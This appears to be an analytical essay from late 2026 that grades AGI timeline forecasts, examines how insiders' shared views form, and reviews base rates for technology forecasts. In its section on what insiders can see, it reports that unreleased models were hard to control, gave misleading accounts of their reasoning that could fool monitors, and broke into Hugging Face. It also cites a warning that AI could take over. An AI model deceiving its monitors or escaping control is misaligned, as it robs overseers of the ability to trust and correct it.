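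In an invented example, the seven computing predictions run at 95% of the expected pace, and the other eight, two in each of four categories, run at 57.5%. The average of all fifteen predictions is (7 × 95 + 8 × 57.5) ÷ 15 = 75%, but the average of the five category averages is (95 + 4 × 57.5) ÷ 5 = 65%.

The lower figure is more useful for predicting when AGI will arrive, because the main uncertainty is what AI will be able to do with a given amount of computing power. The higher figures better measure how accurate the individual numerical predictions were. The median of 84% means that a typical prediction was only slightly behind.

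One part of the grading is too generous. The forecasters report that 80% time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of their April 2025 model, but the graph they published that month contained an error and showed faster growth. Actual growth was 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph. Readers saw the graph, so 0.66 is the better score for the public forecast.

Many of the descriptions in AI 2027 held up well. It predicted that the agents of 2025 would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and that coding agents would start to change programmers' work while personal assistants struggled to attract users. It overestimated the leading company's advantage. Its fictional leader, OpenBrain, was three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors judged that the real leader was at most two months ahead.

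#### The scenario against late 2026

The scenario also included numbers to watch in 2026, among them an annual revenue rate of $55 billion for the leading company. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. That is an annual rate of $68 billion, up about 47% from about $46 billion in the second quarter, so Anthropic passed the scenario's figure several months early.

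Time horizons are much further behind. At the scenario's pace, its 2025 model gives an 80% horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks, by the end of 2026. METR's trend implies about 12 hours. Even the blogger Ramez Naam's higher estimate, 26.7 hours in September, is less than a quarter of the model's figure. At the current pace, horizons will take about another year to reach 120 hours. Unreleased models may already be better than the public ones, but they would need to be far better to close the gap.

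Revenue is ahead of the scenario's predictions, while AI's abilities are behind them. This is the reverse of Dwarkesh Patel's claim that AI becomes impressive quickly and useful slowly. Abilities matter more to the scenario's main prediction, because OpenBrain reaches superintelligence by having AI do its research.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the events of the scenario's final year would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, which pushed those events back to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. At the time, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was the early 2030s. A few months later, Kokotajlo moved his date up to mid-2028 because METR's time horizons were doubling faster.

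The scenario's date for AI hacking was too late. It had an AI model become an expert at finding security flaws in early 2027, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws about a year earlier.

### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner worked on safety research at OpenAI until 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, an essay in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He reached the date by extending two trends. Computing power for training was growing about 3.2-fold a year, and better algorithms added the same again, so together they made training about ten times as effective each year.

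| Prediction | Deadline | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI outpaces many college graduates | 2025 or 2026 | GPT-5.4 scored about 83% on a test of professional tasks | Met |
| AI revenue reaches a rate of $100 billion a year | Mid-2026 | Anthropic at $68 billion in the third quarter | Missed |
| Spending on AI heads towards a trillion dollars a year | 2027 | Ahead of his projections by mid-2026 | Deadline not yet reached |
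| AI can do an AI researcher's job | End of 2027 | Well-defined tasks only | Deadline not yet reached |
| The US government starts an AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | No such project by mid-2026 | Deadline not yet reached |

Several people have graded the essay and agree that he was right about spending. A commentator whom Marcus quotes puts OpenAI's computing contracts alone at $750 billion through 2030. An audit one year after publication found his growth rates for computing power and algorithms roughly right, although individual models were up to about three times above or below the trend.

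One review in March 2026 called the revenue miss Aschenbrenner's clearest error, because the most generous estimate was $60 billion. A reader replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two, with months still to go, was not so bad, and the reviewer softened the wording. Later figures support the reader. If Anthropic's revenue grew by another 47%, its rate would reach $100 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026. That would make Aschenbrenner's prediction about half a year late, with a pace ratio of about 0.8.

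Aschenbrenner expected open models, which anyone can download, to fall behind because leading companies would keep their best methods secret. He also expected America to gain a lasting advantage over China. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind, and one grader marked the prediction wrong. In December the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka put the gap at about three months.

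Critics of that assessment point out that the best models are still secret, and that investors are paying huge sums for the lead. Some of the Chinese progress may also come from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. But if a rival can copy most of a model's ability that way, keeping the model secret gives little lasting protection. Secrecy still delays rivals for a while, and the gap is longer in hacking, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. He also used the prediction to argue that Washington should guard AI companies' secrets as closely as nuclear ones. The prediction has no date, so it gets no verdict, but the evidence so far is against it.

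Two of the gradings relied heavily on Claude to gather evidence and draft the analysis, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Where insiders expected too little

Late in 2024 several insiders suggested progress was slowing. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, told Reuters in November that gains from pre-training had levelled off. Pre-training is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. The investor Marc Andreessen said that month that models seemed to be reaching a limit. In December Google's Sundar Pichai said the easy gains had been made and progress would get harder in 2025.

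That same December, OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It sharply raised the best benchmark scores in mathematics and programming, and METR's time horizons then grew faster.

Sutskever's narrow claim has held up better than the broader talk about a ceiling. The AI Futures Project's best guess in early 2026 was that no company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Companies found other ways to improve their models, mainly by training them to reason. People who thought slower gains from one method meant all progress was ending were proved wrong within weeks. None of these insiders gave a date or a threshold, so their remarks get no verdict and seldom appear in lists of failed predictions.

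AI also advanced faster in mathematics than many insiders expected. In April 2025, Schmidt said that AI would equal the best graduate students in mathematics within a year, which sounded rash. AI may or may not have met that standard by April 2026, but by November it had far exceeded it by proving the Riemann hypothesis, which no graduate student had done. Altman's forecast of "novel insights" was right but gave readers little idea of how large the advances would be.

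### One forecast under two definitions

Musk's April 2024 forecast can count as right or wrong depending on what "smarter than any one human" means. By one definition, AI is smarter if it can solve more kinds of hard problems than any single person. The other requires AI to have no weak spots. Gizmodo quotes IBM's version, in which AGI can "match or exceed the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task".

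The Brier scores below assume that Musk's "probably" meant 70%.

| Definition | Evidence at the end of 2025 | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider range than any one person | Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad, above human experts on machine learning research tasks, and expert answers on law and medicine | Met | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 |
| At least as good as people at every mental task | ChatGPT Agent could not reliably use a drop-down menu | Missed | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |

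The facts are the same in both rows, so more evidence could not settle an argument between people who use different definitions. The second definition is closer to what most people mean by general intelligence, and it is the one that matters for predictions about jobs, since an employer can't hand over a whole job to a system that fails at part of it. But it lets a sceptic deny that AGI has arrived for as long as one weakness remains.

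Sceptics' tests can go out of date too. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten challenges he had set at the end of 2024. One of these was to turn ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. A month later OpenAI released its Yang–Mills proof in that form. This made Marcus's claim hard to defend, although it did not fully meet his challenge, which covered any proof in the mathematical literature.

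Vague terms also let insiders announce success whenever it suits them. In July 2026 Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The singularity usually means the point when AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes too fast to predict. By that standard it had not happened, and about five weeks later he said only that superintelligence "may happen" soon.

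OpenAI's target for March 2028 is better than a promise of AGI, but it still has no numerical threshold. The company could set one now, such as the share of month-long research projects its system must complete without human help.

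## How a shared view forms among insiders

Most AI company leaders agree that AGI is near. When many well-informed people agree, outsiders have good reason to believe them if they reached their views separately. But insiders may have copied one another, joined the same companies because they already agreed, or had the same reasons to sound confident. They may also agree because they have all seen evidence that outsiders have not.

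### How copying can produce agreement

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), showed how a large group can reach agreement based on one or two people's evidence, even if everyone in it reasons well. The paper calls this an informational cascade, which begins when a person's best choice is to follow those who decided earlier, whatever their own evidence suggests.

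Suppose researchers decide one at a time whether AGI is near. Each has private evidence, such as the result of an experiment, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier researchers concluded, but not their evidence. Before anyone has evidence, both answers are equally likely.

1. The first researcher has only her own evidence, so she follows it.
2. The second can infer her evidence from her conclusion. If his own points the same way, he agrees with her. If it points the other way, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.
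3. If the first two agree, the third joins them even if her own evidence points the other way, because theirs outweighs it. Her conclusion then tells the fourth researcher nothing new, so he does the same, and so does everyone after him.
4. If the first two disagree, their conclusions cancel out and the third starts again as if she were the first.

The first researcher is wrong 30% of the time. The second joins her in the wrong answer if his evidence is also wrong (30%), or if it is right but the coin toss leads him to side with her (half of 70%, or 35%). The chance that both are wrong is therefore 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5%. By the same method, the chance that both are right is 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5%. The other 21% of the time they disagree and the process restarts. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer about 25% of the time, which is 19.5 ÷ (19.5 + 59.5).

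| Who decides | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One researcher | 30% |
| A long line of researchers who copy | 25% |
| A majority vote of 3 who decide separately | 22% |
| A majority vote of 25 who decide separately | 2% |

A thousand researchers who copy one another are therefore less reliable than three who vote separately. Copying also starts quickly. In a line of ten people, the chance that no one has started to copy is only about 1 in 2,400.

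A respected leader can make this worse. If everyone knows that the first researcher has slightly better evidence than the rest, the second follows her, and the whole group is only as accurate as she is. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that most of the group would do better if her evidence were slightly worse than theirs, because the second researcher would then rely on his own evidence.

Cascades are also fragile. People in a cascade know that it may depend on very little evidence, so a single public fact can break it, even one slightly weaker than each person's private evidence. If private evidence is right 75% of the time, a line of a thousand people ends up in the right cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if an average of one piece of public evidence appears along the way, and to 98% with an average of ten. In one real case, 60% of growers in a New Mexico village had adopted a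 high-yielding hybrid corn by 1947, but two years later only 3% still grew it, because the villagers had decided it tasted worse.

New models and benchmark results provide public evidence about AI every few weeks, so a cascade about what current systems can do should not last long. A shared belief about when AGI will arrive could last much longer, because nobody can check it until the predicted date.

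The model fits AI researchers only roughly, because they explain their reasons as well as their conclusions. They also give dates and probabilities, which reveal more about their views than a yes or no would. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite another economist's work showing that groups usually reach the right answer when people can choose from a continuous range of options.

Some forecasters say that other people's opinions have influenced them. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his median date for AGI from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, he writes that he forgets why, but thinks it was partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gave some weight, though not much, to the views of AI company researchers who expected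 automated research even sooner than the project's forecasters did. AI company researchers also read *AI 2027*, so some of the opinions each group takes from the other may have started as its own.

### Selection

Someone who thinks AGI is decades away has less reason to join a company founded to build it. Even a modest difference in who joins can change the balance of opinion inside. Suppose 2,000 out of 10,000 AI researchers expect AGI within five years. If 8% of them join a leading company, but only 2% of the other 8,000 do, the companies hire 160 from each group. Without anyone changing their mind, half of the companies' researchers then expect AGI within five years, compared with a fifth of the field.

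The best evidence that this happens comes from *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left them, and nine were academics. Company researchers said that "deep believers" often leave universities for the companies. Most company researchers saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics' views varied more and several expected major obstacles. Former company researchers were divided.

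The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. Ten of the 25 were found through personal contacts and recommendations. Another seven were found by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, so people who already took the idea seriously were more likely to be included.

Larger surveys suggest that selection has a limited effect. The Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic differences between the AI industry members of its panel and the other experts, although few panelists worked at the leading companies. Selection also doesn't make a belief wrong. People who expected rapid progress in language models had good reason to join OpenAI in 2020, and they were right about the progress.

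### Shared sources and social circles

Many insiders know one another outside work. Noahpinion's *AI techies* describes a fairly small subculture of young people in and around San Francisco who cluster around the AI industry and often live in group houses. The show notes for Warzel (2026), *What Do the People Building AI Believe?*, a podcast with the writer Jasmine Sun, describe the AI boom as part gold rush, part ideology and part quasi-religious devotion.

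*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* studies people worried about catastrophic risks from AI, many of whom work at technology companies. It identifies four activities that reinforce one another: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. A student can discover the subject through a reading group, get career advice from the same community, take a job at an AI company, and keep reading the same forums. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that AI safety researchers may have lost some of the strengths of academic life by building their own institutions outside universities.

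These accounts are good evidence of close ties but weak evidence about forecasts, because none measures how much a person's predicted dates change after joining. International comparisons are slightly more informative. Participants who knew Chinese AI research told Field and colleagues that scepticism about runaway self-improvement was widespread there, and a professor from China said that companies cared more about applications and making money. European participants described similar doubts. People in all these places read the same published papers, so local culture probably explains some of the difference in views. But few of them had seen inside a leading American company, so differences in information could also explain it.

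Forecasters can reach the same view without socialising if they rely on the same measurements. Several of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed named METR's time horizons as a key sign of progress, and the AI Futures Project called them the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. If ten forecasters extend the trend in time horizons, an error in it will affect all ten forecasts. Sarma and colleagues warn more generally that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

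Even forecasts made with different methods may be less independent than they look. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project found that three ways of predicting when coding would be automated gave similar dates. They were based on time horizons, company revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo took the match as some reason for more confidence. But the same few people had guessed the inputs to all three, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen numbers that supported their existing views.

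### The cost of dissent

People who fear for their jobs or reputations may keep quiet, which makes a group look more united than it is. There is little direct evidence that AI companies punish staff for expecting slow progress. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that leaders brought up self-improving AI themselves and encouraged discussion of it. One said the discussion included colleagues who did not believe in AGI. But researchers still working at the companies may have been reluctant to criticise their employers, even anonymously.

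The same interviews contain clearer evidence of social pressure in universities, where it works against short timelines. One researcher said anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Another said academics felt they could not discuss it without losing funding. A professor said scepticism was part of academic culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Academic doubt may therefore also be partly conformity, and a forecaster who corrects for social pressure among insiders should do the same for their critics.

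Companies can also restrict what people who share the prevailing view say in public. Kokotajlo had promised a sequel to his 2021 forecast, covering 2027 and beyond. According to Astral Codex Ten, he was limited in what he could say publicly about the future after OpenAI hired him, and the sequel did not appear until he had left. So the opinions that companies allow their staff to share publicly are not a fair sample of what staff think, though the bias could go in either direction.

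Some executives dissent in public. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd" and that Marc Benioff of Salesforce compared the excitement about AGI to "hypnosis". Their dissent is poor evidence about ordinary employees, who have much more to lose by speaking out. Suleyman was also objecting to the goal of superintelligence rather than to forecasts of rapid progress, since he later predicted that AI would automate most white-collar tasks within 18 months.

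### Commercial motives

An AI company needs investors to pay for computing power years before it earns the money back. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that the leading laboratories "need to raise another $20 billion every year", and that managing investors' expectations was central to raising it. More sceptical participants said the companies are encouraged to exaggerate because they answer to investors, rather than to reviewers as academics do.

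Predictions also help companies hire. A researcher who could earn a good salary anywhere may prefer a company that says it is about to make history. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which can speed up the technology and make the forecasts more accurate. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years, became a target for the whole chip industry in this way. A forecast that comes true partly because people believed it is still accurate, but its accuracy depends on continued funding.

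By November 2026 Anthropic had listed on the Nasdaq. A listing gives executives and staff another reason to sound confident, because good news can raise the share price. But it also exposes the company to lawsuits if it misleads investors, so its formal filings should be more careful than its chief executive's interviews.

The financial motive is well documented, but its effect on the predicted dates is harder to establish. Nobody has shown that executives name earlier dates when they are raising money, although a researcher could check this by comparing their statements with funding rounds. Money also can't explain the whole view, because Kokotajlo and Lifland work for a small non-profit and have often expected AGI within a few years. Their agreement makes a purely commercial explanation less likely, but they belong to the same social circles as company researchers, so copying and selection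 remain possible.

### What insiders can see

The best argument for trusting insiders is that they have evidence nobody else has. A former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside the laboratories had watched several rounds of progress at first hand and had seen the arguments that it would stop fail. That experience gives them a good reason to expect more progress, even if everyone they work with expects it too.

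Reporting from late 2026 suggests that insiders can see much more than outsiders. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. In internal tests, the models were difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some produced misleading accounts of their own reasoning that could fool the people monitoring them. None of the models yet surpassed people in virtually every field.

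The companies did not deny there was a problem. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether.

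The sources were anonymous, and the article does not estimate what share of staff they represent. Marketing is an unlikely explanation for what they said, although a story about a dangerously powerful model can impress investors. These employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety, and a halt to releases would hurt the companies that pay them. Public events also support their account. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models broke into Hugging Face.

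Insiders expected this gap to grow. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reasons for keeping the models private were that a release would help competitors and that computing power was scarce. A former company researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would otherwise take $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would earn more by using the model than by renting it out.

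Insiders also risk their careers and other people's capital on AI. These decisions show that they expect AI to be valuable, but are weak evidence of whether they believe AGI will arrive by a particular date. A highly paid job at an AI company is a sensible choice even for someone who thinks AGI is twenty years away, and a data centre can make money if AI is merely useful.

### Forecasters who changed their minds

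The AI Futures Project has published the history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for AGI, which it defines here as AI at least as good as top experts at nearly all mental tasks. The April 2026 figures are their previous dates minus the year and a half by which they said those dates had moved.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
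| December 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Between 2021 and April 2025, the gap between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts shrank from 31 years to three, almost entirely because Lifland changed his. This could be copying, and Lifland has said that the people around him had some influence, but he also gives specific reasons for most of the changes. In 2022, for example, he saw that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU. Kokotajlo had been more accurate about the pace of progress, so it was reasonable for Lifland to move towards his view.

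Both men then lengthened their timelines during 2025. In February, Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gap between benchmarks and real work. In July, Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 after correcting errors in their forecasting model and learning that AI tools had slowed programmers down. They had become famous for a scenario set in 2027, so moving to later dates brought them embarrassing headlines and no obvious benefit.

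### Tests for an echo chamber

An echo chamber and a well-informed group can look the same from outside, because members of both agree with one another and feel confident. They should respond differently to new evidence. Members of a well-informed group should move their predicted dates later after disappointing results and earlier after good ones, and be able to explain why. Members of an echo chamber should change their dates mainly when prominent members do.

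*AI 2027* does fairly well on this test, since its forecasters have moved their predictions in both directions and usually given reasons. Elon Musk does badly, because he has pushed back his date for AGI almost as fast as time has passed and has not explained what he got wrong. AI experts in general may be hard to persuade. In the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), participants rated their beliefs before and after a short reading, and none of the readings changed their views significantly. This is only weak evidence that experts are closed-minded, because a few pages of argument should not change an expert's mind as much as new data would.

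Insiders' public claims about AI sometimes match what they say and do in private. The AI Futures Project reports that some company researchers predict automated research just as confidently in private as in public. Kokotajlo wrote in February 2024 that he expected to need some money within three years, because he thought the chance of AGI would reach 50% at about that time. But Redwood Research's conversations with Anthropic staff suggested that AI was writing much less of the company's code than Amodei had said, and Sam Altman later admitted to more doubt about superintelligence than he had expressed in his 2025 essay.

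Actual bets would be more informative, though they are hard to arrange. Someone who thinks AGI will make everyone rich, or kill everyone, would gain little from winning a bet on it. Insiders could avoid this problem by betting on earlier milestones, such as whether an AI will complete half of a set of month-long research projects by a given date. Companies could also ask staff for anonymous probabilities every few months and publish them later, so that anyone could compare them with the chief executive's statements at the time.

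The most informative test is to show outsiders the same data. METR did something close to this in autumn 2026, when it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) describes the results, which METR published on 5 November. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of tests about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR found that faster growth in computing power could not explain the change. It guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. On that guess, AI's contribution alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

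METR therefore agreed with insiders that AI was already speeding up AI research substantially. Its agreement carries some weight because it has published results that embarrassed the industry before, including the 2025 trial in which AI slowed programmers down. But the 80% is a guess, and the overall speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on assumptions about how hard the test questions were. Most of the tests also had clear goals and answers that a computer could check, the kind of work where AI does best. Readers can't check the conclusion about computing power because the public version of METR's report leaves out the evidence.

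Other forecasters reacted quickly, though many remained unconvinced. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would exist before 2029. Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that such a system would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists others who reconsidered. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that AI could take over within six to twelve months, and Dwarkesh Patel, who had been more sceptical about AI's usefulness, now expected superintelligence by 2030.

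Those changes did follow evidence, but much of the movement came from one report about one company, so it should not count as several separate confirmations. METR is also based in Berkeley, and many of its staff belong to the same social world as the insiders it studies. A better test would be to give the full data to outsiders, such as economists, superforecasters and sceptical academics, and ask each of them for a probability before they see anyone else's. Sarma and colleagues suggest that a trusted consortium could handle the companies' confidential data, which would make such a test possible without publishing it.

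## The longer record of technology forecasts

Most people judging an insider's forecast will never see the AI companies' private data, but they can look at how often similar forecasts came true, which forecasters call the base rate. Researchers have graded technology forecasts going back to the 1950s, but even formal reviews report success rates from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what reviewers counted as a success.

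### Predictions of human-level AI since 1950

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI that could match people. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart.

The paper reported that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 expert forecasts (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern. A popular explanation is that a date about twenty years away is close enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too distant for a failed prediction to embarrass them during their career.

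The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake, as Armstrong and Sotala agree. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the database never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each forecaster reached a date. Some people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, had ended up in both groups.

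Armstrong then regrouped the forecasters by occupation. Among predictions by researchers working on general AI, 54% put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% of those by futurists, 27% of those by other AI researchers and 13% of the rest. The groups are small, but the tendency to predict AI in about twenty years remains after the correction. It is strongest among researchers working on general AI, as one would expect if people who think it is near are more likely to choose that work.

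The database also over-represents people who wanted to make a public prediction. It counts a 1970s survey of computer scientists as a single entry, although most respondents seem to have thought, correctly, that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. The early failures are therefore better evidence about the most outspoken researchers than about the field.

Today's insiders mostly give dates two to five years away, instead of the safer twenty. Sarma and colleagues found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. Forecasters now seem to be responding to events, or at least to one another.

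### Reviews of long-range forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright 2002) reports that a panel of eight experts graded the list and found that about 45% had come true. The panel gave its best ratings to forecasts such as "pervasive business use of computers" and its worst to human hibernation.

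Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he admits that their wording is somewhat ambiguous. If they gave each item a 90% chance, their average Brier score was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than always answering 50%.

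*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports a much more favourable result. Ten senior US Army scientists graded 81 forecasts for 2020, taken from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. The average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true. But Kott and Perconti counted a technology as having arrived if a tested prototype existed anywhere in the world, even if no army used it. By that standard, a 2016 forecast of driverless taxis by 2020 would have been right, because Waymo had opened its service in the Phoenix suburbs by then.

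Other reviewers have set a stricter test, which also penalises forecasts for being too cautious. *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (Fye and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful only if the error was at most 30% of the forecast's time horizon, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more from government reports, research institutes and other organisations.

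| Review | Forecasts | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, predicted in 1967 for 2000 | Judges rated the forecast good and timely | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 years or more ahead | Within 30% of the time allowed | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 on technology, population, the economy and other subjects, 10 years or more ahead | Within 30% of the time allowed | 35% |
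| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology for 2020 | Working technology exists somewhere | 76% |

A forecast passes the 30% rule if its pace ratio is between about 0.77 (1 ÷ 1.3) and 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7). Sergey Brin's forecast of self-driving cars fails with a ratio of 0.62, and so does *AI 2027*'s first year at 0.65. Leopold Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast would pass at about 0.8, even though it missed its date. Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast about the game Diplomacy, with a ratio of 3, would fail because it was too cautious.

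Forecasts about information technology came true more often than forecasts about physical technology in both studies that compared them. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the computing and communications forecasts correct, but no more than half in any other field. Kott and Perconti found average accuracy scores of 0.87 for technologies that gather or process information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. The recent record is similar. AI systems reached most of the predicted benchmark scores, while self-driving cars came years later than predicted.

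None of these reviews measures how often forecasters failed to predict something that happened. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps their most serious limitation. This limitation matters for AI because a reviewer who grades only published predictions will never count the advances that nobody predicted.

### Can anyone grade long-range forecasts?

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and found its results hard to learn from. His *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) gives seven reasons why old forecasts are hard to learn from in general. One is that many are too vague to grade. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 doesn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast must be.

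Even precise forecasts can be hard to check, because agencies stop publishing the relevant statistics. Mullins could verify only 435 of 761 otherwise gradable forecasts. Few forecasters said how confident they were, and few had reason to expect that anyone would check their forecasts. Reviewers rarely know how hard a forecast was, because nobody asked ordinary people the same question at the time. The studies also seldom show which methods caused the better results, or whether those results apply to other kinds of forecast.

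Muehlhauser's objections mean that neither 14% nor 76% is a reliable estimate of the general accuracy of technology forecasts. The reviews are still useful, but they are better evidence about overconfidence and differences between fields than about overall accuracy.

### Futurists and political experts

The programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of famous futurists, starting with Wikipedia's list of futurists to avoid hand-picking bad ones. Several had made predictions too vague to score. Of the others, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% of his predictions right, Kurzweil 7% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had put Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%, citing the same Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that Luu graded.

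For comparison, Luu added some people remembered for good predictions. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50% and the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Caplan did it mostly by betting against other people's rash claims, and a success rate means little without knowing how hard the predictions were. Luu also chose this second group for being accurate, which exaggerates the gap between the groups.

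Luu's explanation is more useful than the scores. The poor forecasters applied one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially, while the accurate ones, such as Yegge and the early leaders of Microsoft, knew their field in detail. This gives AI insiders an advantage in predicting what AI systems will do, but not in predicting what will happen to radiologists.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock reached similar conclusions from a much larger study of political and economic forecasts, published in 2005. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) summarises the study. About 280 experts made some 28,000 predictions. On average they did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule of always predicting more of the same. Experts who relied on one big theory did worst. Those who used many sources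 and often changed direction mid-argument did better, and sometimes beat the simple rule.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject the common claim that the study proves experts predict no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. They also add results for forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Specialists in nuclear weapons were better than other forecasters at predicting which countries would openly become nuclear powers, with average Brier scores of 0.034 against 0.057. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage on their own subject (0.097 against 0.092). The samples were tiny, with only 15 nuclear specialists across two rounds. Still, the results suggest that expertise helps with some long-range questions and not others, so insiders need to show a record on the kind of question they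 are answering.

### The State of AI Report

The annual State of AI Report (2026) has one of the few complete records of AI forecasts. Its publisher, the London investment firm Air Street Capital, ends each edition with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades all of them a year later, so readers can calculate a success rate for the full set.

Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the firm counts 33 (48%) as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Half credit for the partly right ones raises the score to 57%. The predictions for 2026 had the lowest share of hits, two out of ten, although five more were partly right.

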